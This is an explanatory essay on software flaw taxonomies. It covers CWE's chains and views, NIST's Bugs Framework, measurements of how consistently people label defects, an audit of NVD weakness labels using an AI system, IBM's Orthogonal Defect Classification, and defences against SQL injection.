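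### Chains of weaknesses

The programmer's original mistake in Heartbleed was failing to check the stated length against the real one. That mistake is CWE-130, which is not in the table because it belongs to another part of the tree. MITRE therefore records Heartbleed as a *chain*, in which CWE-130 leads to CWE-126. MITRE's *Weaknesses for Simplified Mapping of Published Vulnerabilities* also describes *composites*, whose weaknesses must all be present at the same time rather than in sequence.

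Chains, in which one weakness leads to another, remove some of the overlap between classes. In Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, SQL injection is a kind of input validation error. CWE's research tree instead treats poor input validation as a separate weakness that can lead to SQL injection, so an analyst can record both without choosing between them. Christey reported that classification became much simpler once the team learned to recognise chains.

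Some cases remained unclear. In Java, an object can have a cleanup routine that is supposed to call a more general one. A programmer who forgets this call has failed both to follow a specification and to release a resource properly. Christey thought this could be either a composite or a chain, and left the entry with two parents.

People who label real flaws often leave out chains. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a database run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces a GitHub record that labels Heartbleed with CWE-119 and CWE-125. Both labels are correct, but CWE-119 adds nothing to CWE-125, and a programmer would not learn from either to check the length field.

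### Several views and four marks

An entry keeps the same number in each of CWE's views. MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* describes a view for software developers, with about 400 weaknesses in two levels, and a research view, with all of CWE's weaknesses under ten pillars. A third view has the roughly 130 weaknesses most common in the NVD. MITRE also kept Seven Pernicious Kingdoms as a view so that people who already knew that scheme could continue to use it.

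*A Comparison of the CWE Development and Research Views* (Christey, 2008) assessed the two views against Amoroso's tests. The research view was meant to have mutually exclusive classes and give repeatable results, but Christey did not expect ordinary developers to find it intuitive. The development view was meant to be familiar and easy to browse, even if its classes overlapped more and its results were less repeatable.

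Even the research view did not achieve exclusivity. Its entries averaged 1.2 parents, compared with 1.1 in the development view and 1.0 in Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, neither of which had exclusivity as a stated goal. Christey conceded that exclusivity had been "difficult to accomplish". The evidence for repeatability was informal. On many occasions, two members of the CWE team had separately given a flaw the same label.

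MITRE marks each entry as allowed, allowed with careful review, discouraged or prohibited for labelling vulnerabilities, to steer people towards useful labels. It tells analysts to choose a base or variant whenever an accurate one exists, but in *CWE-125* it warns against forcing a flaw into a more specific entry just to follow this advice. If a report mentions only "improper access control", which matches a pillar, MITRE recommends reading the report's references to find something narrower.

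The prohibited entries include headings that only collect related weaknesses. One such heading, MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, doesn't describe any mistake that a developer could correct. MITRE used to call these headings "categories", and people confused them with classes. It renamed them "groupings" in CWE 5.0, released in October 2026 (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026). The same release introduced the "Overlaps" relationship and let MITRE state the dimensions on which two related weaknesses differ.

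### NIST's Bugs Framework

Irena Bojanova, a computer scientist at NIST, began developing the Bugs Framework in 2014 and published its full description a decade later (Bojanova (2024), in *Bugs Framework (BF)*). The framework, which its website calls the "Periodic Table of Bugs", is meant to let people specify flaws unambiguously, using classes that do not overlap.

*Bugs Framework (BF)* (Bojanova, 2023) starts from the operations that programs perform, such as checking data, moving a pointer (a stored memory address) or reading from memory. Each operation belongs to one class. The analyst describes a weakness by its cause, the operation that went wrong and the resulting error, choosing each from a fixed list. That error becomes the cause of the next weakness in the chain, until the last one produces a security failure such as leaked data. A formal grammar, similar to those of programming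 languages, controls how the terms may combine.

The Bugs Framework describes Heartbleed in three steps. The program does not verify the stated length, so it uses the wrong size. It then moves a pointer past the end of the buffer. Finally, it reads the memory there and exposes the contents. CWE's chain has only two steps and omits the pointer's movement, so the Bugs Framework explains more exactly how the mistake leads to the leak.

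An analyst needs to know a lot about the code to write a Bugs Framework description. Christey complained in PLOVER that many researchers reported only the final error, such as a crash, without finding its cause. An analyst working from such a report could still choose a broad CWE class but would have to leave much of the Bugs Framework description blank. Even with exclusive classes, analysts can disagree about where a chain begins. One might start Heartbleed with the missing check, and another with the design decision to let the sender state a length.

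The Bugs Framework has not been adopted nearly as widely as CWE. Bojanova's *Bugs Framework* lists 19 CVE records as worked examples, including Heartbleed, and Bojanova has also been building larger datasets. By comparison, the NVD has given CWE labels to more than 200,000 records, according to a March 2026 poster (Bojanova, 2026). The poster translates these labels into Bugs Framework terms, and about 60 per cent of them fall into two broad groups, input checks and memory. So the framework currently relies on CWE labels to show which kinds of bugs are most common. One of the poster's goals was still to make the framework "the standard".

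CWE had an eight-year head start, so comparing the two projects isn't a clean test of precision against popularity. They also cooperate to some extent. In October 2026, MITRE thanked Bojanova and 25 others for helping write a new CWE entry on hardware.

### Why people kept using CWE

The best-documented reason is the connection to CVE. Martin and colleagues planned from the start to give each CVE record a CWE label, and the NVD later did this on a large scale, so anyone who works with CVE records comes across CWE numbers even if they don't care about taxonomy. CIRCL's database has more than 11,000 vulnerabilities under CWE-125 alone. MITRE also ranks the 25 most dangerous weaknesses each year, and its 2025 ranking drew on 39,080 CVE records (MITRE, *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights*, 2025).

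CWE has also had a paid maintainer throughout. The US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors it, and MITRE operates the centre that manages it. MITRE has revised the entry for CWE-125, for example, 30 times since 2008, often to change its relationships with other entries, but the entry has had the same number since 2006. People can therefore keep using old labels while MITRE rearranges the hierarchy above them. A maintainer can't be the whole explanation, though, because a government agency also backs the Bugs Framework.

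The role of tools and buyers is partly documented. Martin and colleagues named Fortify, Klocwork, Microsoft and several other companies as partners in defining the entries, and wanted buyers to use CWE in contracts and when comparing scanners. These plans gave companies good reasons to adopt CWE. It is plausible that contracts then kept it in use, but the plans don't establish that. Once a vendor's scanner reports findings by CWE number and a customer tracks them by those numbers, the vendor and the customer both have a reason to resist a change.

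People outside MITRE also contribute to CWE, but their work probably explains its growth better than its survival. The 26 people who worked on the new hardware entry came from chip makers, universities, government and elsewhere, but MITRE added hardware weaknesses only in 2020, when CWE was already well established.

Tolerating overlap probably helped the CWE last, but of the possible reasons it is the hardest to test. When a weakness still had several reasonable classifications after review, Christey's team at MITRE kept them. This let MITRE absorb competing schemes without first deciding which was right, and publish a usable list while the old arguments continued. However, there is only one CWE, so it can't be compared with a version that had stricter rules.

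Overlap can also be useful when a flaw has more than one possible repair, as the fingerd flaw did. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, written at IBM in 2005 for people who build code-checking tools, gives the example of a component whose author and user understand its vague documentation differently. Two labels suit the resulting flaw because it can be detected in two places and fixed in two ways.

### The case against CWE

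Critics can reply that wide use hides poor structure. We can infer from a count of labelled records that people needed labels, but not that the labels were right or that anybody learned from them. MITRE itself concedes that people who handle vulnerabilities do not yet identify root causes accurately at scale. Much of CWE's fine detail may also go unused. Cyentia's *The Evolving CVE Landscape* reports that the number of different CWE labels in a typical month's disclosures rose from about 20 to more than 130 over a decade, though some of that increase must reflect the growing number of disclosures. CWE has 956 weaknesses, so most still do not appear in a typical month.

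Popularity also makes the structure harder to repair. CWE 5.0 involved major changes to 1,179 entries and a new data format that could break existing software, so MITRE had to release a parallel version, 4.21, for organisations that still depended on the old format.

These criticisms are fair, but they don't show that a cleaner scheme would have done better. That would take a test in which ordinary analysts labelled the same incomplete reports more accurately with the Bugs Framework than with CWE. Until then, the case for putting adoption first is fairly strong. Thousands of people can use an imperfect list to search, compare tools and share reports, and the maintainer can learn from their mistakes what to fix. A cleaner scheme with few users gives its designer much less of this information.

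Adoption is a weaker defence of CWE's overlapping classes when analysts use them to count mistakes. An analyst could count Heartbleed as a failure to check a length, a memory error, or both, depending on the rules they choose. Two reports could therefore use valid CWE labels and still disagree about which kind of mistake is most common.

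## How often do people give the same software flaw the same label?

People who know the code and choose from a few distinct classes usually agree on the kind of defect. Outsiders with only a written bug report agree much less often. The main experiments used ordinary software defects, so the most detailed evidence on security flaws comes instead from an audit of the NVD's weakness labels from August 2026. The audit concluded that few of the labels were plainly wrong but that many were less specific than they could have been.

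### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest way to measure agreement is to count how often two people choose the same label, but some of that agreement is luck. Suppose two analysts each call 90 per cent of flaws "input errors" out of habit and the rest "other". They will match on about 82 per cent of flaws without reading a single report (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore usually report *kappa*, which corrects for chance:

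κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of items on which the two people agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Pₑ is calculated by multiplying the share of items that the first person put in each class by the share that the second person put there, then adding up the results for all classes. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that it could be. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

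Changes to the operating system Linux provide a worked example. Software engineers sort changes to existing programs into corrective ones, which fix faults; adaptive ones, which suit the program to new hardware or data; and perfective ones, which add features or improve speed or documentation. In a 1978 survey, managers had put corrective work at 17.4 per cent of the total. Schach, Jin and colleagues (2003), in *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories*, examined the actual changes to three programs, including Linux, and found that the corrective share was more than twice as high in each. That result depends on how people label changes, so it matters whether two people would label them alike. Shape of Code's *Classification of code updates* (2026) gives the labels that two people assigned to 215 changes from the first 20 versions of Linux. The rows are one person's labels and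 the columns are the other's:

| | Corrective | Perfective | Adaptive | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | 82 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Perfective | 5 | 99 | 0 | 2 | 106 |
| Adaptive | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| All | 87 | 115 | 2 | 11 | 215 |

They agreed on 82 + 99 + 2 + 9 = 192 changes, so Pₒ = 192/215 = 0.893. The agreement expected by chance is

Pₑ = (98 × 87 + 106 × 115 + 2 × 2 + 9 × 11) / 215² = 0.450,

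which gives

κ = (0.893 − 0.450) / (1 − 0.450) = 0.805.

*The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications* (El Emam and Wieczorek, 1998) uses guidelines that rate a kappa below 0.4 as inadequate, one above 0.6 as good and one above 0.75 as excellent. These thresholds are conventions, and how much agreement is enough depends on the conclusion at stake. In the Linux table, 21 of the 23 disagreements were about whether a change was corrective or perfective, so the corrective share was 46 per cent by one person's labels and 40 per cent by the other's. That gap hardly matters for checking whether the share is far above 17.4 per cent, but it would matter a lot to a manager who wanted to know whether the share had fallen by five points since last year.

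Kappa also depends on how common each class is. Suppose two analysts choose between two classes and agree on 90 of 100 flaws. If each analyst uses both classes 50 times, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If each instead uses the first class 90 times and the second 10 times, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa drops to 0.44. A low kappa may therefore just mean that one kind of flaw dominates the collection.

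Kappa can even rise when two people differ more in how often they use each class. Suppose they sort 100 flaws into two classes and agree on 60, and one of them uses the first class 60 times. If the other uses it 70 times, kappa is 0.13, but if the other uses it only 30 times, kappa is 0.26. Because of these problems, *Using the ISO/IEC 9126 product quality model to classify defects* (Vetrò, Zazworka and colleagues, 2012) reports raw agreement alongside kappa.

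Labels can be wrong even when kappa is 1. Two analysts who read the same misleading bug report may well choose the same wrong class. To test whether the labels are correct, someone has to compare them with better evidence, such as the faulty code and its fix.

### Insiders and outsiders

El Emam and Wieczorek studied unusually well-informed classifiers at a German company that was developing a data analysis program of about 30,000 lines. Before each review meeting, the person who had written the code and one other person read it separately, listed the defects they found and gave each defect one of eleven labels. The labels came from a modified version of Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC), which IBM designed so that the mix of defect types would reveal problems in a project. Three people took part, in two pairs. Kappa was 0.66 for one pair and 0.82 for the other.

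These figures cover only the defects that both inspectors found, which were 99 of 432 for the first pair and 41 of 173 for the second. Defects that two people notice separately may be easier to classify than the rest. El Emam and Wieczorek therefore simulated the missing labels 1,000 times, based on how each inspector had labelled other defects, and kappa almost never fell below 0.6. But the simulation assumed that inspectors would label the defects they had overlooked about as consistently as the ones they had found, which may not be true. About two-thirds of the second pair's 41 defects were also documentation problems, such as missing comments, and these are probably easy to recognise.

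Outsiders did much worse. *Two datasets of defect reports labeled by a crowd of annotators* (Hernández-González, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) describes 962 reports about Compendium, a program for mapping ideas and arguments, and 675 about software from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. A different group of five people labelled each set, deciding which of 13 qualities, such as reliability or usability, each defect affected. They had little information beyond the text of the report.

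Shape of Code calculated a kappa of about 0.3 for the Mozilla reports and a slightly lower one for Compendium. The Compendium figure is probably a mistake, because the calculation seems to count "bug", "feature" and "support" as labels when they are values of a separate severity field. The published counts imply a kappa of roughly 0.4 instead. All five people chose the same label for 23 per cent of the Compendium reports and 17 per cent of the Mozilla ones. One person put 288 Compendium reports under "capability" (the software's ability to do its job), while another put 16 there.

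The comparison with the German inspectors is imperfect, because the inspectors classified what was wrong with the code, while the outsiders classified which quality of the software suffered. Still, a 2004 experiment by Kennet Henningsson and Claes Wohlin also suggests that general education can't replace knowledge of the program. Eight people with at least a master's degree but little experience classifying defects separately labelled 30 defects from a repository, using another variant of ODC. They did not reach satisfactory agreement.

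### Training and guidelines

Training seems to help with defects that resemble the training examples. *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification* (Falessi and Cantone, 2006) reports an experiment with 112 second-year students. After six hours of lectures on ODC, the students had up to three hours to sort 24 planted defects into six classes. Each defect was in its own short piece of code, with comments that showed the repair.

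On average, 69 per cent of the students chose the most popular label for a defect. The figure was 54 per cent for defects unlike any in the lectures and 89 per cent for defects of a kind that the lectures had covered at least twice. The chance that two students disagreed was 60 per cent for the first group of defects and 17 per cent for the second. All the students attended the same lectures, so these figures compare different defects rather than trained and untrained people, and some of the defects may have been easier to label. The most popular label may also have been wrong. Falessi and Cantone planned to ask IBM's experts for the correct labels later.

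The students rarely realised that a case was doubtful. If they were unsure, they could give a defect two labels or none, but they gave exactly one 97 per cent of the time. Most students who disagreed with the majority signalled no doubt. A project that asks its classifiers to flag difficult cases will therefore probably miss many of them.

Written rules did not improve agreement in an experiment by Vetrò and colleagues. Three master's students and three experienced engineers classified defects from a company's web application by the software qualities each defect harmed. Each person labelled 26 reports with basic instructions, then 26 more with extra rules, for example that any crash affects reliability. Because people could choose several qualities for one defect, the researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that gives credit for partial matches. With the extra rules, agreement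 fell in five of the six pairs. The second batch of reports may have been harder, but all six participants said the rules were not very useful.

All six would have paid for more information in the reports instead. The company's developers had fixed every one of these defects, so the reports were good enough for their main purpose. But an outsider who has to classify a defect doesn't know the program well enough to fill in what the report leaves out, as a developer can.

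### Fewer classes

People agree more when they have fewer classes to choose from. When Vetrò and colleagues offered six broad qualities, kappa for the pairs ranged from 0.21 to 0.61. When they divided the same six into 22 narrower ones, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.49. The experienced engineers agreed more than the students did, but only on the narrower classes.

Merging classes that people confuse also helps. At the German company, developers had trouble telling "data" defects from "assignment" defects, such as variables with the wrong starting value. When El Emam and Wieczorek combined the two classes, kappa for the first pair rose from 0.66 to 0.73, and for the second pair it stayed at 0.82.

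Merging two classes always makes the labels less informative, so it makes sense only when both classes would lead to the same repair or the same change in practice. Otherwise, it is better to define the difference more clearly, which El Emam and Wieczorek suggested as the alternative to merging "data" and "assignment".

CWE is far harder to apply than any of these schemes, because it has many more classes and some differ only in detail. We therefore expect analysts to disagree often about the exact entry, even when they agree about the general kind of mistake.

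### An audit of 15,556 labels

In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) compared labels with the underlying code. They collected 15,556 open-source software vulnerabilities disclosed between 2017 and 2026 for which the developers' fix was public, and built an AI system called CWEAgent to identify the root cause of each.

CWEAgent starts from the 842 weaknesses that MITRE allows as labels. A language model turns MITRE's definition of each into a profile with eight fields, such as the root cause, the conditions that trigger the weakness, the security property it breaks, and the weaknesses people might confuse it with. For each vulnerability, a second model gathers the description, any security advisories, the repair and the relevant code, and writes a profile with the same fields. CWEAgent then narrows the candidates, scores the remaining ones from 0 to 100 and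 picks the best. It is instructed to look for root causes instead of consequences. If the result is uncertain, it can gather more evidence and try again, up to three rounds in total. When its label differs from the NVD's, a third model, the *arbitrator*, judges whether the NVD's label is still defensible.

Nong and colleagues tested the two parts separately. The first test used 100 vulnerabilities for which two of the researchers agreed that the NVD's label was clearly right. CWEAgent gave 85 of these the same label as the NVD and another seven a different but defensible label. A larger language model that had to answer in one step, without collecting further evidence, got 74 exactly right. The test left out every ambiguous case, so CWEAgent probably does worse on ordinary records.

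The arbitrator's test also had 100 cases, half with wrong NVD labels and half with right ones. It decided 90 correctly. It caught 42 of the 50 wrong labels, and when it flagged a label as wrong, it was right 98 per cent of the time.

The results for the whole collection were:

| Outcome | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CWEAgent and the NVD have the same label | 7,732 | 49.70% |
| The labels differ but overlap, for instance because one is broader | 3,890 | 25.01% |
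| The NVD's label is a defensible alternative | 990 | 6.36% |
| The evidence contradicts the NVD's label | 564 | 3.63% |
| The evidence supports the NVD's label, and CWEAgent is wrong | 2,380 | 15.30% |

Both labels are reasonable in the second and third rows, which make up 31.37 per cent of the records, and the last row consists of CWEAgent's own mistakes. By this count, the evidence at least partly supports the NVD's label in 96 per cent of records, so the first row does not mean that half of the NVD's labels are wrong.

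However, many of the labels are vague. About 16 per cent of the records have labels that MITRE discourages or prohibits, such as "improper input validation". CWEAgent could not match these labels exactly because it could choose only from the entries that MITRE allows. The vague labels are seldom false, but a programmer still has to read the code to find out what went wrong.

Two of the researchers then checked all 564 contradicted labels by hand. They confirmed 434 as errors, which is 2.8 per cent of the whole collection, and found no error in the other 130. So 77 per cent of the labels the arbitrator flagged were wrong, well below the 98 per cent in its test. One likely reason is that half of the labels in the test were wrong. When errors are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of flagged cases.

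Nong and colleagues also argue that labelling has got worse, but their evidence is weak. The share of contradicted labels was 1.0 per cent for 2017 and 3.1 per cent for 2026, but peaked at 6.1 per cent for 2019. They also point out that the share of labels that were exact or defensible fell from 86 to 78 per cent between 2017 and 2026. Most of that fall came from CWEAgent's own mistakes, which rose from 13 to 19 per cent of records, rather than from worse labels in the NVD.

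### Six kinds of error

Three of the researchers sorted the 434 confirmed errors into six patterns:

| Pattern | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence instead of root cause | 23.1% | Reused encryption numbers, labelled as exposure of information |
| Wrong member of the right family | 21.3% | Reading past the end of a buffer, labelled as writing past it |
| Wrong kind of injection | 19.5% | Running outside text as Python code, labelled as injection into a database query |
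| Wrong kind of access failure | 15.3% | Linking a verified user to someone else's account, labelled as missing authentication |
| Heading from the wrong branch | 10.3% | Failing to check a language setting, labelled as a "business logic" error |
| Extra label without support | 7.8% | Cross-site scripting, also labelled as command injection |

A few errors about files and paths fitted none of the six.

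CVE-2026-26014 is an example of the most common pattern. The flawed software used the encryption method AES-GCM, which needs a different number, called a *nonce*, for every message encrypted with the same key. The software picked its nonces at random, so the same one could come up twice. If one repeats, an attacker can work out the secret that protects messages from tampering and then forge messages. The root cause is nonce reuse, which has its own entry, CWE-323. The NVD instead labeled the flaw CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, which describes what the attacker gains.

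This error can mislead anyone who relies on the label. A programmer who read only "exposure of sensitive information" might look for a place where the software reveals secrets, but the fix is to make sure nonces never repeat. A researcher counting flaws by label would count this one as an information leak and not as nonce reuse.

In the second pattern, people could agree on a label and still be wrong. The description of CVE-2022-1160, a flaw in the text editor Vim, mentioned a "heap buffer overflow" but not whether the program read or wrote past the end of the buffer. The NVD labeled it an out-of-bounds write, and two analysts who had only the description might both have chosen that label. But a crash report showed that the program was reading past the end, and the developers fixed the flaw by marking where the text ended so the program would stop there.

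The wrong labels generally fitted the flaw's description or end result, and choosing the right one required looking at the fix or the mechanism. This is consistent with the experiments on ordinary defects, in which people who had only a report agreed less with each other than people who knew the code.

A table of corrections would fix few of these errors. The 434 errors included 384 different pairs of wrong and right labels, and about 95 per cent of the pairs occurred only once. The main exception was confusion between writing and reading past the end of a buffer. In about 80 per cent of the errors, the wrong and right labels belonged to different families of weaknesses.

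### Differences between organisations

The labels also varied with the organisation that assigned the CVE number. Among the 15 organisations with the most records, the share of exact matches ranged from 39 per cent for the software company Red Hat to 84 per cent for the WordPress security company Wordfence. The share of contradicted labels varied much less and never exceeded 4.5 per cent in this group. Nong and colleagues recommend that people consider which organisation assigned the number when deciding how far to trust a label. Labels on critical vulnerabilities were no more accurate than those on medium ones, so a high severity rating was not a reason to trust a label more.

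The advice about organisations is reasonable, but the cause of the differences is unclear. Some weaknesses are much easier to label than others. Of the NVD's cross-site scripting labels, 89 per cent matched exactly, compared with 22 per cent of those for "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Nong and colleagues attribute most of the differences between projects and programming languages to such variation, but they do not report comparing organisations on the same weaknesses. Wordfence may label carefully, or it may mostly handle flaws that are easy to label. It also had only 79 records in the collection.

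Sometimes the NVD's analysts introduced the error. In the account-linking example, the assigning organisation had correctly chosen "improper authentication". The analysts added "missing authentication", although an outside service did check who the user was.

### What the audit leaves open

The audit does not measure how often people agree, because an AI system assigned the comparison labels. That system had made mistakes even on clear cases. Measuring human agreement would require two or more analysts to label the same CVE records independently, using the same evidence.

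The 434 confirmed errors are the most reliable result, because two researchers read the repairs and advisories. They judged the records separately and agreed with a kappa of 0.87. But both belonged to the team that built CWEAgent, and they reviewed only the labels that the arbitrator had marked as wrong. The arbitrator had missed eight of the 50 wrong labels in its test, so it probably missed some in the main collection too. It never examined the 7,732 records on which CWEAgent and the NVD agreed. If a misleading advisory led CWEAgent and the NVD to the same wrong label, the audit counted that as a success.

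The line between "defensible" and "wrong" also depends on the arbitrator's instructions, which were to accept a label as defensible when one label named the root cause and the other named the resulting weakness or impact. MITRE wants labels to name the root cause, so a stricter judge would count many of these labels as errors. The confirmed errors include only about 100 cases of confusion between cause and consequence, and the true number could be much higher. For example, the NVD had labelled 448 records as exposure of sensitive information, and the audit classed three-quarters of those labels as overlapping or defensible.

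The results may not apply to closed-source commercial software either. Every record in the collection had a public fix, but makers of closed-source software often publish only a short advisory. That leaves less evidence for analysts assigning labels and for anyone auditing them.

### Classifiers that learn from existing labels

Training a classifier on the NVD's existing labels is the obvious way to automate labelling, but the classifier also learns the NVD's habits, including the use of "improper input validation" for almost anything. If researchers then test it against other NVD labels, repeating those habits raises its score and giving more precise answers lowers it. Nong and colleagues avoided the training problem by building CWEAgent's profiles from MITRE's definitions.

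In *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, Mosievskiy (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, label 318,979 vulnerability descriptions. The National Vulnerability Database already had labels for 244,866 of them, and Claude's label was identical in 73.1 per cent of those cases. The figure rises to 84.5 per cent if a broader or narrower version of the same weakness counts as a match.

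This is much higher than the 49.70 per cent in the audit, but it doesn't mean the labels were more accurate. Claude read only the descriptions and chose from 205 classes, while CWEAgent also looked at the code and chose from 842. If the NVD's analysts also relied on the description, they and Claude could easily have made the same mistake.

Mosievskiy checked 100 of the disagreements by hand and judged Claude's label clearly better in 72 and the NVD's in three. Nong and colleagues' arbitrator favoured the NVD's label more often, upholding it against CWEAgent's in 30 per cent of the 7,824 disagreements it judged and rejecting it in only 7 per cent. The two checks measured different things, since a label can be less precise than another without being wrong. Mosievskiy also worked alone, was not a CWE specialist, and read Claude's reasoning before deciding.

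Mosievskiy then trained a small classifier mainly on Claude's labels and tested it on 1,000 recent vulnerabilities from a public benchmark that treats the NVD's labels as correct. The classifier matched the NVD's label exactly in 75.6 per cent of cases, and in 86.5 per cent when broader and narrower versions of the label also counted. So 109 of its 244 apparent mistakes differed from the NVD's label only in their level of detail. In many of these, the NVD had labelled the flaw simply as an out-of-bounds write, while the classifier specified which area of memory the program had overrun. Training on Claude's labels removed some of the NVD's labelling habits, but the classifier may have learned Claude's instead.

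## When does naming a class of flaw help to get rid of it?

Naming a class of flaw helps most when one change in how people write software prevents the whole class, and when tools can enforce that change. Google has sharply cut memory errors in Android by writing new code in a safer language. SQL injection has had a general fix since at least 2004, but it remains near the top of MITRE's list of dangerous weaknesses. Both kinds of flaw kept appearing for many years after they were named, so naming a class does little unless people use a fix for it.

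### Protection Analysis and its patterns

The Protection Analysis project's classes were meant mainly to help people find flaws. In the 1970s, only experts could find security errors in an operating system, and their results depended on their skill and motivation. Bisbey and Hollingworth wanted to split the work into methodical subtasks that needed much less expertise and depended as little as possible on who did them or how motivated they were.

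The project relied on *patterns*, which *Pattern-Directed Protection Evaluation* (Carlstedt, Bisbey and Popek) calls formalised descriptions of error types. The researchers took known errors, reduced them to abstract patterns, and searched other systems for matches. A pattern for the xterm flaw, for instance, might be a program that checks an object by name and later uses it by the same name, when someone else can change what the name refers to in between.

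The project never properly automated these searches. According to *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, the researchers sketched algorithms for detection tools, but the static analysis of the time was not good enough to carry them out. Tsipenyuk and colleagues also considered the project's procedure for turning errors into patterns incomplete. The project's classes may have been sound, but they were of little practical use until someone could build the tools.

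Aslam later judged static analysis "not viable" for finding input validation and synchronization errors, but by 2005 researchers were using it successfully on both. One tool looked for user-supplied numbers that the program never compared with any limit. It didn't check whether the limit was correct, so a malicious programmer could easily have fooled it, but it found many accidental flaws.

*A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, a paper by IBM researchers, avoids leftover classes such as "other concurrency flaws" because a tool builder learns almost nothing from them. It also separates faulty checks on memory addresses from faulty checks on other values, such as file names, partly because researchers used different techniques to detect the two.

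### IBM's Orthogonal Defect Classification

Another group at IBM had used classes to find weak points in the development process instead of in the code. In the scheme of Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992), in *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, the programmer who fixes a defect gives it one of eight types, depending on what the fix changed:

| Type | What the programmer corrects |
|---|---|
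| Function | A significant capability, which requires a formal design change |
| Interface | The way a component interacts with other components or devices |
| Checking | A missing or faulty check on data before the program uses it |
| Assignment | A few lines of code, such as a wrong starting value |
| Timing or serialization | The management of shared or real-time resources |
| Algorithm | The way the program carries out a task, without a design change |
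| Build, package or merge | A mistake in combining code or tracking versions |
| Documentation | Publications or maintenance notes |

Chillarege and colleagues had programmers classify each defect by its fix, which programmers know because they have just made it. They decided against asking which stage of development had let the defect in, because programmers would have to guess and the answers would amount to an opinion survey. Analysts can instead link each defect type to a stage. For example, function defects point to high-level design, whether the team finds them early or late.

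Suppose a team records these defects while developing a payroll program:

| Stage of checking | All defects | Function defects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design inspection | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Function test | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| System test | 60 | 24 | 40% |

A team should find most function defects early and very few by the system test, so the 24 found late suggest that the design still has gaps. The low figure in the middle suggests that the function test, which should catch such gaps, missed them. Chillarege and colleagues interpret this high-low-high sequence the same way and recommend overhauling the function test. A manager who saw only the totals might order more system testing instead.

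A similar shift occurred in a real IBM component. In the last of four periods, which roughly matched the system test, the number of defects almost doubled and function defects rose to almost half of the total. This suggested that the design needed another review rather than more intensive testing. However, the researchers had chosen the component because they knew its development had gone badly, so the pilot shows that the defect types could have given a warning, but not how often they would give false alarms.

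In another case, classification did change people's actions. The scheme also records a defect's *trigger*, the condition that brings it to light. Reviewers of a product that interacted heavily with other products had found no interface defects by checking its compatibility with them. This looked suspicious, and the review team turned out to lack experience across products, so IBM held a second review.

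Identifying triggers also helped with memory errors. Boundary conditions, such as values at the edge of a permitted range, were the main trigger of memory corruption in the operating system MVS. Timing triggered only 12.4 per cent of cases, although many people at IBM had believed it triggered most of them, which would have justified testing on many hardware configurations. Chillarege and colleagues concluded that inspecting the code for boundary conditions would find more of these defects for the same money or less.

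Recording a defect took from under a minute to four minutes. Labelling was quick because the programmer already knew the fix, and the labels were useful because somebody was responsible for each stage they pointed to. An outsider labelling a vulnerability from a short advisory has neither advantage.

### Mechanisms and consequences

Labels help developers more when they name a flaw's mechanism rather than its consequence. The NVD's label for the reused nonces, exposure of information, named the consequence. According to CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), attackers can use SQL injection to steal, change or delete data, or make it unavailable, but one fix prevents all of these attacks. The label "data theft" would group SQL injection with Heartbleed, which needs a different fix, a length check.

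The distinction is not always clear. Tsipenyuk and colleagues named "buffer overflow" after the attack that the coding error makes possible. In their example, a version of Adobe Reader copied a user's data into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it would fit. They expected developers to think of this as careless use of one copying function, so they placed buffer overflow under input validation, a broader heading that named the mistake.

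A label can also name the mechanism and still suggest a weaker fix. The formal name of CWE-89, "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command", might lead a programmer to look for dangerous quotation marks and escape them. *Four of those 'continuing to appear' CWEs contributed to 36 CVEs* (Joe, 2025), a message to a CWE mailing list, gives an older name, "Failure to Preserve SQL Query Structure". The older name is closer to the better fix, which is to set the structure of the query before adding any outside text.

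### SQL injection and parameterised queries

With a *parameterised query*, the shop's page first sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname. The database works out the structure of the command before the page sends the surname separately, so it treats whatever the visitor types only as text to look up. If someone enters a quotation mark followed by more SQL, the database searches for a customer with that entire string as a surname and finds no match. Prompt injection also mixes data with instructions, although the comparison has limits.

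CISA and the FBI prefer parameterised queries to cleaning up input, which they call brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often easy to bypass. Programmers who clean up input have to anticipate every dangerous character everywhere outside text enters a query. Parameterised queries make this unnecessary for values such as surnames. But their placeholders can't stand for table or column names, so a page that lets visitors choose how to sort their orders still needs another safeguard.

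MySQL, a widely used database system, has supported this method since 2004, but SQL injection has continued to cause great damage. In 2023, the criminal group Cl0p used it to steal data through MOVEit, a file transfer program. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) reports that the security company Emsisoft counted 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people affected.

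SQL injection also rose from third to second place in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), so it is clearly still common. But a rank is weak evidence of a trend, because it depends on how common and severe other weaknesses are. The amount of software has also grown, so programmers may make this mistake less often per line of code than in 2004.

Cross-site scripting, which came first on the same list, has also persisted. Programs can prevent it by encoding outside text before putting it into a web page. For example, they can replace "<" with a code that the browser displays as "<" but does not treat as the start of an instruction. Both weaknesses have been on MITRE's list since 2009, as has operating system command injection, in which outside text becomes part of a command to the computer itself.

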